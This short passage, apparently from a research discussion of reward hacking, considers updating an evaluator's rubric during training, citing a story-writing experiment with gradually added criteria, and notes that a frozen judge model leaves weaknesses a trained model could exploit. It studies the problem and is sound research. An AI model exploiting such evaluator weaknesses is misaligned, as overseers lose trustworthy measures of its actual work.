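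Updating the evaluator during training has had some success, for example when Motwani and colleagues gradually added criteria in their story-writing experiment. A changing rubric gives the model less time to exploit any one weakness. However, a frozen copy of the original model judged the stories throughout training, so a weakness in how it read them would have remained exploitable.
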